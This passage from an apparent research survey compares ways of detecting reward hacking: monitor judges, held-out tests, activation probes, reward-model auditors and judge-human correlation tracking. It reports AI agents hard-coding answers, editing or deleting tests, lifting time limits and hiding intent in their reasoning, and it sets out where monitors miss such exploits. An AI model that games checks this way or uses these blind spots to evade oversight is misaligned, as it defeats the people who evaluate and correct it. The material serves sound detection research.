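*EvilGenie* compares a model judge with two simpler detectors. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI each attempted 154 programming problems. One detector flagged programs that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test, and the other flagged any change to the test files. The judge read the problem and the final program, but not the tests or the agent's commands. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

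The following counts, calculated from the paper's results, treat hard-coded answers and edited tests as hacks. The judge's results cover only Codex and Claude Code.

| Detector | Programs checked | Hacks caught | Other programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 462 | 7 of 14 | 7 |
| File-edit detection | 462 | 1 of 14 | 5 or 6 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 308 | 9 of 11 | 3 |

The held-out tests flagged four honest programs, each of which failed only one held-out test because it was too slow or missed an unusual case. The other three flags were on *heuristic* solutions, shortcuts that work for many inputs but not all. Three of the seven missed hacks looked like ordinary failures because the agent had hard-coded only some of the answers, so they failed even the visible tests. The remaining four passed every test, as did three of Claude's heuristic solutions.

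File-edit detection cannot catch hard-coded answers, which accounted for 13 of the 14 hacks. Nearly all its flags were for cases where Gemini had deleted the test script after passing the tests with a correct program, perhaps from a habit of tidying up. (The paper reports six deletions in one place and five in another.) In the one hack it caught, Gemini had removed the time limit from the test script, but the submitted program was also correct under the original script.

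Most of GPT-5's mistakes were on nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers or were wrong. Both missed hacks involved a problem with an incorrect test. A program written to satisfy that test looks like an honest error to a judge that cannot see the test. Two of the false alarms were on programs that calculated the right answer and then printed it with the number of decimal places the tests required.

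These results probably make all three detectors look better than they are. The reviewers read the flagged programs but only spot-checked the rest, so a hack that every detector missed would usually not be counted. The paper also reports 12 hacks by Codex and Claude, although its other figures add up only if there were 11. With so few hacks, the ranking of the better judges is uncertain. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors on the 145 unambiguous problems, and GPT-5 made one.

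Programming-contest problems are short and clearly specified. GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 1% of legitimate programs written for them, compared with a false-positive rate of 4.6% in METR's monitoring of longer, more complex tasks.

### What a pooled score hides

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on a wider range of material, using 5,021 examples from six public datasets, about half of them exploits. Each monitor read the task and the response as plain text and gave a probability of gaming from 0 to 100, with 50 as the threshold. Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain long sessions in which an agent uses tools over many turns.

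| Monitor | Pooled AUROC | Accuracy on the other four datasets | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 96.1% | 80.2% | −15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 95.9% | 82.5% | −13.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 91.9% | 81.2% | −10.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 88.3% | 76.2% | −12.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 73.6% | 83.0% | +9.4 |

A sixth monitor, Grok 4.1 Fast, also reached 0.960, but it became unavailable before the tests on MALT.

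Qwen's overall accuracy of 93.1% is close to its result on the easier material and doesn't show the drop, partly because MALT and TRACE supply only 936 of the 5,021 examples. If they had supplied half, overall accuracy would have been about 88%.

Another problem with pooled AUROC is that it also compares exploits from one dataset with honest work from another. Suppose a monitor gives exploits 90 and honest answers 10 on short tasks, but gives everything 50 on long ones. Its AUROC on the long tasks is 0.5, so it would be useless to a team that monitors only long sessions. In a pool with equal numbers of exploits and honest answers from both task lengths, it still ranks every short exploit above all the honest answers, and every long exploit above the short honest answers. Only the long exploits and long honest answers tie, and ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.875.

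For the four stronger monitors, most of the lost accuracy on MALT and TRACE came from missed exploits, with recall falling by 25 to 28 points. GPT-5 Nano showed the opposite pattern, probably because it flagged examples too readily, including 35% of all honest ones. Quan and colleagues do not claim that length or tool use caused the gap, since the datasets also differ in their tasks, exploits and how people labelled them.

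The results also vary by type of exploit. The range in this table covers the four stronger monitors.

| Type | Examples | Accuracy of the four | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering, such as rewriting the checker | 334 | 98–100% | 58% |
| Style gaming, such as padding an answer | 2,261 | 91–95% | 66% |
| Deception, such as hiding how an answer was found | 407 | 90–92% | 90% |
| Evaluation gaming, such as hard-coding answers | 1,976 | 79–92% | 86% |
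| Environment exploitation, such as changing a time limit | 43 | 54–72% | 79% |

The high accuracy on style gaming is weak evidence that monitors would notice the biases that Soumik measured, because the gaming in these examples is easier to detect than it would be in practice. In School of Reward Hacks, the largest dataset, the task description includes the rule for scoring the answer. For example, a recommendation letter might earn points for positive words, so the agent fills it with superlatives. A monitor that reads the task can see both the scoring rule and the agent's response to it. But when a judge has an undisclosed preference for bullet points, the transcript shows only a neatly formatted answer.

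Gemini had the lowest false-positive rate, 2.2%, and caught about 89% of exploits. But if the base rate of exploits were 1%, only about 29% of its flags would be correct.

Training a monitor on examples of gaming does not always improve it. Quan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on five of the datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this so that each dataset was held out once. AUROC improved on five of the six, but on School of Reward Hacks it fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

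### Why long coding sessions are hard

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents TRACE, a dataset of 517 coding sessions, 268 with exploits and 249 without, averaging about 26 messages each. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, which cover 54 kinds of exploit, and three software engineers checked them. The model was instructed to write subtle exploits that emerge gradually, and honest sessions that take some effort to recognise as honest.

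GPT-5.2, the best monitor, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it read one session at a time and 63% when it compared sessions in groups. This rate is the average of two F1 scores, one for exploits and one for honest sessions, although the paper describes the second result as detecting 63% of hacks. On an even mix of exploits and honest sessions, flipping a coin would score about 50%.

The low scores seem to reflect caution more than an inability to recognize exploits. Claude Opus 4.5 was always right when it flagged a session, but it flagged very few. When it reviewed sessions in groups of ten, its detection rate rose by 34 percentage points. A hard-coded benchmark result may look like ordinary code until the monitor sees how other agents handled similar work. The prompt and threshold probably matter too. In Quan and colleagues' tests, the much cheaper Qwen 3.5 Flash must have classified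 at least 64% of the TRACE sessions correctly, even if it made no mistakes on MALT.

Monitors were best at identifying mechanical exploits, such as modified tests, and worst at identifying exploits that depend on the purpose of the work, such as leaked information, tool misuse and style manipulation. Deshpande and colleagues read 34 sessions per monitor to find out why. Some monitors accepted an exploit because the user in the session had accepted it or because the agent had disclosed it. Others treated a fake solution as poor engineering rather than an exploit.

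After a monitor correctly flags a long session, someone still has to find the exploit in it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, which tests whether models can locate the hacking in the work of AI research agents. The paper reports that current agents cannot do this well enough.

### When the reasoning is missing

An agent's reasoning often gives an exploit away, but a monitor may not have access to it. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how much losing that access matters. They told three models to look for ways to pass a task's checks without doing the task, and collected 3,632 successful exploits across 331 tasks. They made two altered copies of each transcript. In the *sanitised* copy, they rewrote the reasoning to remove any mention of hacking. In the *stripped* copy, they kept only the agent's commands and their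 results. GPT-5.4 rated every version from 0 to 1, along with 2,352 honest runs.

| Version of the exploit transcripts | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Sanitised | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Stripped | 0.92 | 0.44 |

At a threshold that flags 5% of honest runs, the monitor caught about 2,990 exploits with the reasoning and 1,600 without it, even though AUROC fell only slightly.

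In the sanitised copies, the exploits that became hardest to tell from honest work were *algorithmic simplifications*, where a trivially simple method happens to pass, and *constraint loopholes*, which satisfy the letter of the task but not its purpose. Their AUROC fell by 0.04 and 0.03 respectively. The commands in these runs look much like an honest programmer's, so much of the evidence had been in the stated intention. With the commentary stripped, AUROC was 0.88 for exploits by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.95 for those by GPT-5.4.

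The comparison is flawed because the honest runs appear to have kept their reasoning throughout, since their average score is identical in all three rows of the paper's results. A monitor without access to reasoning would have to judge honest runs without it as well, which might change their scores. The original transcripts may also be unusually revealing, because the agents had instructions to cheat and no reason to hide it.

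More reasoning does not help every monitor. Quan and colleagues found that removing reasoning lowered AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950 for Qwen 3.5 Flash but raised it from 0.779 to 0.849 for a small Qwen model. Qwen 3.5 Flash did nearly as well with only suspicious excerpts as with the whole transcript when it chose the excerpts itself (AUROC 0.958), but not when GPT-5 Nano chose them (0.879).

Reasoning can also be present but misleading. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on maths problems where the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. The models learned to copy it while writing out a plausible derivation. To detect this, the researchers cut the reasoning off at several points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how often the answer earned the reward. A model that has copied the answer can give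 it almost at once, whereas solving the problem usually takes most of the reasoning. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used, and a score above the average from before training counts as gaming.

In one of the maths tests, this method reached an F1 near 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. The method is also called TRACE but is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name. TRACE the method works only if the exploit is easier than the task, and it could wrongly flag a capable model that solves an easy problem immediately.

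### Inside the reward model

When a reward model scores an answer, it turns the text into lists of numbers, called *activations*, and reduces the last of these lists to a single score. Two answers can have very different activations but the same score. A detector that reads the activations may therefore distinguish a good answer from an exploit even when their scores are the same.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained such a detector, called the Auditor. This small neural network takes the reward model's activations for an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is genuine. A second model, the Hacker, learns to write answers that get high rewards and also fool the Auditor. The two train against each other while the reward model stays fixed.

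The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. Its genuine examples are answers that people preferred in an existing dataset. Exploits are harder to label, because the Hacker sometimes gets a high reward for a good answer. For each prompt, the dataset has a preferred and a rejected answer, and the difference between their activations gives a direction that roughly represents improvement. Beigi and colleagues compare this with the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer and calculate

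S = (1 − C) · G.

C is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated. G measures how far the Hacker's reward exceeds that of the preferred answer, as a multiple of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If the rejected answer has a reward of 0.4, the preferred answer 0.8 and the Hacker's answer 1.0, then G is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. If C is 0.9, S is only 0.05, so the answer is probably just good. If C is 0.2, S is 0.4. The Hacker's answer then gained its extra reward in a way unlike the improvement people chose, which makes it a better example of an exploit.

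The main test used 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85.

| Method | Average for genuine answers | Average for exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor reading the activations | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward alone could not separate the two groups, because Beigi and colleagues had selected answers with similarly high rewards. The Auditor separated them best, but the comparison favoured it. The genuine answers came from the same pool as its genuine training examples, so it may partly have learned to recognise that pool. GPT-4 is also an old model that was not trained for this task, and a current monitor might do better.

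The paper also reports a less impressive result, an average AUROC of 0.82 for the Auditor across sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), overlong answers and gaming of code tests. Elsewhere, it reports that the Auditor misses 5% to 9% of exploits and wrongly flags 4% to 7% of genuine answers. Those error rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.85 in every setting, so the two sets of results must come from different test answers.

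An Auditor trained on sycophancy also worked fairly well on overlong answers, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from code gaming was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62, so an evaluator cannot assume that an Auditor will recognise a new kind of exploit. The method also requires access to the reward model's activations, which a company renting a judge from another developer usually lacks.

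### Reading the agent while it writes

A detector can read the agent's activations instead of its judge's. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one version of a model on examples of gaming and another on ordinary instructions. They trained simple classifiers to tell the two versions' activations apart at each token, averaged the results over each response, and flagged responses that averaged 0.5 or more. The signal was strongest early in the reasoning in Llama and grew towards the end in Qwen. But the training labels record which version wrote the text, not whether the model cheated in a particular answer, so the classifier may partly detect traces of the fine-tuning.

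Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HackTrace*, labelled individual runs instead. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, using prompts that allowed shortcuts, and GPT-5.4 judged most of them. Their main activation-only detector scores every token and averages the eight highest scores. An average over the whole program would dilute the signal from the few tokens where an agent writes something like a hard-coded answer.

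On problems where the agent could edit the tests, activation detectors were much better at identifying shortcut attempts when their training data labeled all such attempts as positive, not just the successful ones. Detectors trained on all attempts reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00, compared with 0.13 to 0.65 for those trained with only successful exploits labeled positive. Some shortcuts fail, as when an agent deletes one test but another still catches the bug, and labeling only successes as positive turns these failed attempts into examples of honest work.

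On new problems, the detector that uses only activations had an AUROC of 0.987 for comparisons between runs on the same problem. A simple classifier that used only features of the finished files had an AUROC of 0.985. Combining several activation detectors with the file features gave 0.997, so the activations add some accuracy. They are also available before the agent has finished writing, and they require little extra compute because the agent produces them anyway. The combined detector takes about 8 milliseconds and needs no further run of the language model.

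The combined detector caught 99% of shortcuts at a 1% false-positive rate. But Qwen3-8B took shortcuts in only 0.9% of runs under a neutral prompt. If the detector performed equally well on those runs, about 47% of its flags would be correct.

Detection was worse for some kinds of exploit that were missing from the training data. AUROC stayed at 0.99 for unfamiliar shortcuts in the solution itself, but was only 0.76 to 0.82 for tampering with the tests. In a different programming environment, AUROC fell to 0.634 for the detector that averages the eight highest token scores, which Jiang and colleagues had chosen because it did better on their own problems. Another way of combining the token scores reached 0.917.

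## Comparing the proxy score with a trusted measure during training

Most of the detectors so far look for signs of gaming in an output, a transcript or a model's activations, without measuring true quality, H. *Proxy-truth tracking* measures H on a sample of the policy's outputs. At each checkpoint, evaluators score a sample twice, once with the training judge and once with a measure they trust more, usually human ratings. If the two sets of scores drift apart, the policy may be learning to exploit the judge.

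### Setting the alarm

The system that Akter and colleagues built around EST includes a tracker of this kind. It calculates the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and human scores, which is 1 when the two rise together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The first few checkpoints, when the policy has had little time to learn any tricks, show how much ρ normally varies. After this calibration, the tracker recalculates ρ over a sliding window and raises an alarm if the drop, Δρ, satisfies

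Δρ > μ + 2σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes during calibration.

Suppose five calibration checkpoints have correlations of 0.88, 0.80, 0.85, 0.79 and 0.88. Their average is 0.84 and their standard deviation is about 0.04, so the tracker flags any later checkpoint with a correlation below about 0.75.

If the noise follows a bell curve, a healthy checkpoint has a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the mean. That figure assumes the true mean and standard deviation. If they are estimated from only five values, the chance of a false alarm is about 7% at each checkpoint.

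A slow decline in the correlation can also go undetected. Akter and colleagues' protocol recalibrates the threshold every 20 checkpoints, so a gradually worsening correlation could come to be treated as normal. Slow drift explained 22% of the 50 cases they examined in which their detectors missed gaming in reinforcement learning.

### Three checkpoints of warning

In the summarisation runs, the correlation with the GPT-4 judge fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth. The tracker flagged the decline at checkpoint 4, after a drop of 0.15. With the Llama judge, the correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.58, and the tracker flagged the decline at checkpoint 3, after a drop of 0.12. Across all conditions, the median warning came three checkpoints before people noticed worse output.

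Akter and colleagues count a decline as noticeable once people prefer the policy's outputs in less than half of comparisons. Quality could fall for several checkpoints before that happens, so a warning three checkpoints earlier may still come after the decline has begun. The paper also gives a human win rate of 52.1% for training without any correction. This is above half, so it would not count as a noticeable decline unless the figure is an average over the run.

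The published protocol does not match these runs. It reserves checkpoints 1 to 5 for calibration, starts monitoring at checkpoint 6 and uses a window of 50 checkpoints. But the runs had only ten checkpoints, and both flags came during the checkpoints reserved for calibration. At checkpoint 3, the tracker had only two earlier values for estimating normal variation.

### How many labels the alarm needs

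A correlation from a small sample is noisy. The Fisher transformation,

z = ½ · ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)),

turns it into a number with a standard error of roughly 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of labelled outputs. The difference between two checkpoints then has a standard error of √(2/(n − 3)). A fall from 0.84 to 0.69 changes z from 1.22 to 0.85, a difference of 0.37. The table gives the size of each flagged drop in standard errors.

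| Labelled outputs per checkpoint | GPT-4 judge, 0.84 to 0.69 | Llama judge, 0.79 to 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

With 50 labels per checkpoint, the drop for the GPT-4 judge is 1.8 standard errors and could easily be chance. Averaging the three earlier checkpoints would give a steadier baseline and raise the drop to about 2.2 standard errors. A hundred labels per checkpoint gives a fairly reliable alarm for this judge but not for the Llama judge, and a run with ten checkpoints would need 1,000 labels.

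If Akter and colleagues' 1,200 labelled pairs are spread evenly, each checkpoint has about four per condition, so a correlation computed from them is almost pure noise. Either the reported decline is based on human scores that the paper does not describe, or we can learn little from the timing of the flags.

They also state that the system needs no further human labels after calibration, apart from occasional recalibration. Their protocol requires 100 labelled samples at the start and makes later audits of 50 samples optional. The claim is plausible for EST, which needs only the judge, but not for the tracker, because calculating the correlation between judge and human scores at checkpoint 8 requires human scores for checkpoint 8.

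### Inflation that correlation misses

Adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. If people give four answers 4, 5, 6 and 7 and the judge gives them 5, 6, 7 and 8, the correlation is 1. If the policy then learns a trick that raises the judge's score for every answer by two points, the judge gives 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the correlation is still 1. The change appears only in the *mean gap*, the judge's average score minus the human average, which rises from 1 to 3.

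A trick usually spreads gradually, and the correlation changes oddly as it does. Suppose a judge is perfectly accurate except that it adds 0.5 to any answer containing a certain phrase. True quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 and does not depend on the phrase.

| Share of answers with the phrase | Correlation | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.25 |
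| 90% | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The correlation falls while some answers have the bonus and others don't, then recovers as the exploit spreads to the rest. An evaluator who started tracking late, or checked rarely, could mistake complete exploitation for no exploitation.

Correlation can also fall without gaming. Suppose training makes the policy's answers more alike, halving the standard deviation of their true quality, while the judge's random errors stay the same size. A correlation of 0.84 would then drop to 0.61, which is the whole decline that Akter and colleagues report for GPT-4. They do not say whether the spread of human scores changed. A narrower spread alone would not change the mean gap, so tracking both the gap and the correlation helps to distinguish it from gaming.

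Judges with similar correlations to human ratings can have very different gaps between their scores and those ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges had correlations of 0.275 and 0.340, but one overrated answers by 23 points on average and the other by 9.5. A gap that grows during training is a warning sign of gaming. A large gap alone is not, because a judge may overrate answers from the start. Measuring the gap, unlike measuring correlation, requires people and the judge to use the same scale.

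The mean gap has another advantage, which is that judge scores can stretch a small number of human labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a method that starts with the judge's average over many outputs and corrects it by the judge's average error on a random, labelled subset. If people label n of the N outputs that the judge scores, the result is about as precise as

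n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

human labels alone. With 50 labels among 1,000 outputs, this gives 152 effective labels at a correlation of 0.84 but only 77 at 0.61.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human labels an evaluator needs to reach a given precision. With 2,000 judge scores, matching the precision of 200 human labels takes 65 human labels if the correlation between judge and human scores is about 0.84 (ρ² = 0.70), and about 130 if it is 0.61. By lowering this correlation, gaming increases the number of human labels needed for tracking when tracking matters most.

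### Stronger judges in place of people

Many teams avoid the cost of human labels by using a stronger model as the trusted measure. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical questions. GPT-4o mini rewarded each answer according to a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, graded the Qwen model's answers on a separate medical benchmark.

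The scores from both judges rose at first. Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises. Errors that change with the policy could, so they also examined which criteria GPT-4o mini wrongly credited and found signs of template-like answers.

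A second model is a weaker check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The two small judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* had a correlation of 0.53 with each other, well above either judge's correlation with people. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this risk with a panel of three models from different companies. But the panel uses the same rubric as the training judge, so it cannot detect anything the rubric leaves out. In one comparison, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original.

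Scores from different groups of people are not interchangeable either. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. If a team replaced its experts with crowdworkers halfway through training, the tracker would raise an alarm even if the policy had not changed.

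Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no labels or judges during training. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the evaluator compares how likely the policy is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities get closer as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four of their main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. That makes the signal a promising cue for when to stop training, though all four runs started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

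### From a batch to a single output

The correlation between judge and human scores can't be calculated from a single answer, which has only one score of each kind. This is less of a problem in Akter and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, where each episode has many time steps with both a proxy reward and a true reward. Their tracker calculates the correlation over 50 steps and flags a drop of more than 0.5.

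For language models, the tracker could flag every output from a suspicious checkpoint. Its precision would then equal the share of those outputs that involve gaming, which averaged 14% to 22% in these runs. But Akter and colleagues report a precision of 68.1% and a recall of 70.8% for correlation tracking on individual outputs, and say that it catches 67% to 71% of the exploits built to get past EST. They do not explain how the tracker classifies a single output. The paper also gives the same precision and recall for the full system without EST, which includes the reasoning detector, so it is unclear whether these figures describe the tracker alone or that larger system.

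An evaluator can calculate the gap between judge and human scores for a single answer only after a person has scored it, by which point there is little left to detect. With rubrics, an evaluator can more usefully compare judgments on individual criteria. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Each rejected criterion belongs to a particular answer, so a reviewer can see what the judge got wrong. Often the judge had credited an answer that contained only one of the two things a criterion required.

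A batch alarm can also be a reason to trust another detector's flags more. If tracking shows that the share of exploits has risen from 1% to 17%, the precision of a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate rises from about 15% to about 79%.

### Dating the start of an exploit

It is hard to test an early warning without knowing when gaming began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address this with CHERRL, the training environment that plants a known bias in a judge. One judge scores an answer by the rubric. A second checks for a planted feature, such as the answer praising itself, and the policy's reward is

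J = clean score + 0.5 · b,

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues date the onset of hacking to the first step at which two signals are both high. The average gap between the reward and the clean score must reach a threshold, and so must the share of top-scoring answers that contain the shortcut. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%, and took the most common result as the onset.

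By construction, the gap is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means 20% of them do. The onset therefore marks the spread of the shortcut and doesn't measure whether quality fell. Later tests on HealthBench, a set of health questions, did show a fall. The policy trained with the self-praise bias dropped from 42.8 before training to 36.1, while one trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The clean score is also a model's judgement, and in a small check it differed from human scores by 0.095 on average.

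Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, using four biases on each. Three of these were a lexical bias that favours particular words, a tone bias that favours warm closing phrases, and a format bias that favours a three-part structure. Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench, probably because the model rarely used the favoured tone or format on those tasks.

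| Run | Odds ratio | Onset step (range over thresholds) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

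The *odds ratio* compares how common the feature is in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers. Within each dataset, the policy found biases sooner when their odds ratios were higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training rewards such features along with good work before the policy exploits them for their own sake, whereas features that accompany failure start at a disadvantage.

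The explanation is reasonable, but it is based on only six runs, and the odds ratios are unstable. When Wang and colleagues used only the first 30 steps, the ratio for the format bias rose to 1.01 and the ratio for the lexical bias on HealthBench fell to 0.78, even though the lexical bias took hold 210 steps earlier than the format bias. The odds ratio also does not account for how often the policy produces the feature, which is half of Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure. The size of the bonus also matters. On HealthBench, the lexical bias took hold at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.

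Once hacking began, most shortcuts spread by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The format bias spread more slowly, which is why its onset has a wide range. The structure seems to have been difficult for the policy to produce. When asked directly to use it, the model succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

### Finding the onset from the logs

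The clean score isn't available outside such an environment, so Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads only the contents of an ordinary training log: the step, prompt, rubric, answer and reward. The agent compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about which feature has changed, and writes code to count how often that feature appears at different steps. It then narrows the search to the period when the feature became common.

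The best version's estimates were off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs, 82 of them in the format run, where the estimate still fell within the range. Two estimates fell outside their ranges, by five and six steps. Claude Code had a total error of 198 steps with the same Qwen model and 269 to 420 with three Claude models. Simple monitors that read a few answers at a time, without comparing steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A single answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks harmless, and the problem shows only when nearly every answer ends that way.

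At about $0.05 per run, the agent is far cheaper than human labels. It can find when the policy's style changed and whether the reward favoured the change, but it has no independent measure of quality, so a policy that learned to write clearer headings might look much the same as one that was hacking. All six runs used to test the agent contained hacking, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The two runs without hacking would have been natural controls, but they were not included in the test. The agent also had the complete log, including late answers in which the shortcut was obvious, so its accuracy in dating an onset afterwards does not show that it could have raised an alarm at the time.

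Deng and colleagues try to warn of exploitation before training starts. Their simulator, SimHack, tracks the probability that the policy will solve each programming problem, exploit a loophole or do neither, and learns from earlier runs how these probabilities change. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the policy's attempts are exploits. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, SimHack predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%. Estimates from five actual runs of the larger model had an error of 23.5%, because onset varies widely between repeated runs. SimHack depends on a program that recognises the exploit in the earlier runs, so it can forecast onset for a known loophole but not whether the policy will discover a new one.

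## Exploits that survive a detector's test

Researchers often test a detector on exploits that it was designed to find. EST, for example, looks for marks that an answer gained through its layout, and works best on answers that did. But an invented statistic can also raise a judge's score, whether it appears in a plain paragraph or in bullet points. To find out how much a detector misses, an evaluator has to test it on exploits that it was not designed to find.

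### A definition that depends on the detector

Let T₁ to Tₙ be the changes that a detector makes to an output y. The output is a *stable exploit* for that detector if

|J(Tᵢ(y)) − J(y)| ≤ ε for every i, and J(y) − H(y) ≥ γ,

with J and H on the same scale. Here ε is a change in score too small for the detector to react to, and γ is the smallest overrating that the evaluator cares about. Suppose a judge gives 8.5 out of 10 to a health answer that cites a study that does not exist, while an expert gives it 3. The answer gets 8.4 as plain paragraphs and 8.5 without its headers. The score has barely moved, although 5.5 of its points are undeserved. For a detector that deletes each citation and grades the answer again, the same exploit might not be stable.

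Every detector of this kind misses some exploits, unless the changes expose every flaw in the judge. The detector's verdict depends only on the n + 1 scores that the judge gives to the output and its variants. If a sound answer gets the same n + 1 scores as the one with the invented study, the detector will pass both or flag both, whatever the threshold. The two answers differ in true quality, but the detector can't measure that. Adding another change helps only if it affects the two answers' scores differently, and the detector can still miss other exploits.

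Software testers have a similar problem when nobody knows a program's correct output. In *metamorphic testing*, they check whether the outputs for related inputs are consistent with each other. For example, replacing a word with a synonym should not change whether a program classifies a film review as positive. A survey of the method, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), explains that such a relation is a necessary condition of correctness, so a violation reveals a fault. Passing proves much less, because a program that classifies every review as positive passes every synonym test.

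Image classifiers fail in this way on *invariance-based adversarial examples*, which *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) defines as inputs altered so that their true class changes but the classifier's output does not. Better-known attacks instead change the output with edits that should not matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that defending a classifier against these attacks made it less accurate on invariance-based examples. A judge trained to ignore small changes of form might similarly start to ignore small changes that matter, such as a missing "not".

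### Predicting which errors a test will miss

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, worked out which errors their own tests would miss and then checked the predictions. In their setting, a language model reads a description of a planning problem, such as finding the cheapest way to deliver parcels with vans and trucks, and writes it as equations for a solver. The solver often returns a plan even if the equations are wrong, so Li and Hai change the numbers in the problem and check that the best plan responds as it must. For example, a larger budget can never make the best plan worse.

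They started from 326 correct sets of equations, none of which the tests flagged, and planted 6,947 single errors of eleven kinds. The table shows six of these kinds.

| Planted error | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising instead of minimising, or the reverse | 326 | 100% |
| A constraint that points the wrong way | 849 | 73.3% |
| A missing constraint | 846 | 42.9% |
| One number ten times too large | 750 | 38.8% |
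| Every cost or profit doubled | 326 | 0% |
| An extra constraint that has no effect in the tests | 326 | 0% |

Li and Hai had proved that the tests would never catch the last two. Doubling every cost is harmless because the same plan is still the cheapest. The extra constraint is harmless for the numbers that the tests tried, but it could rule out the best plan with other numbers.

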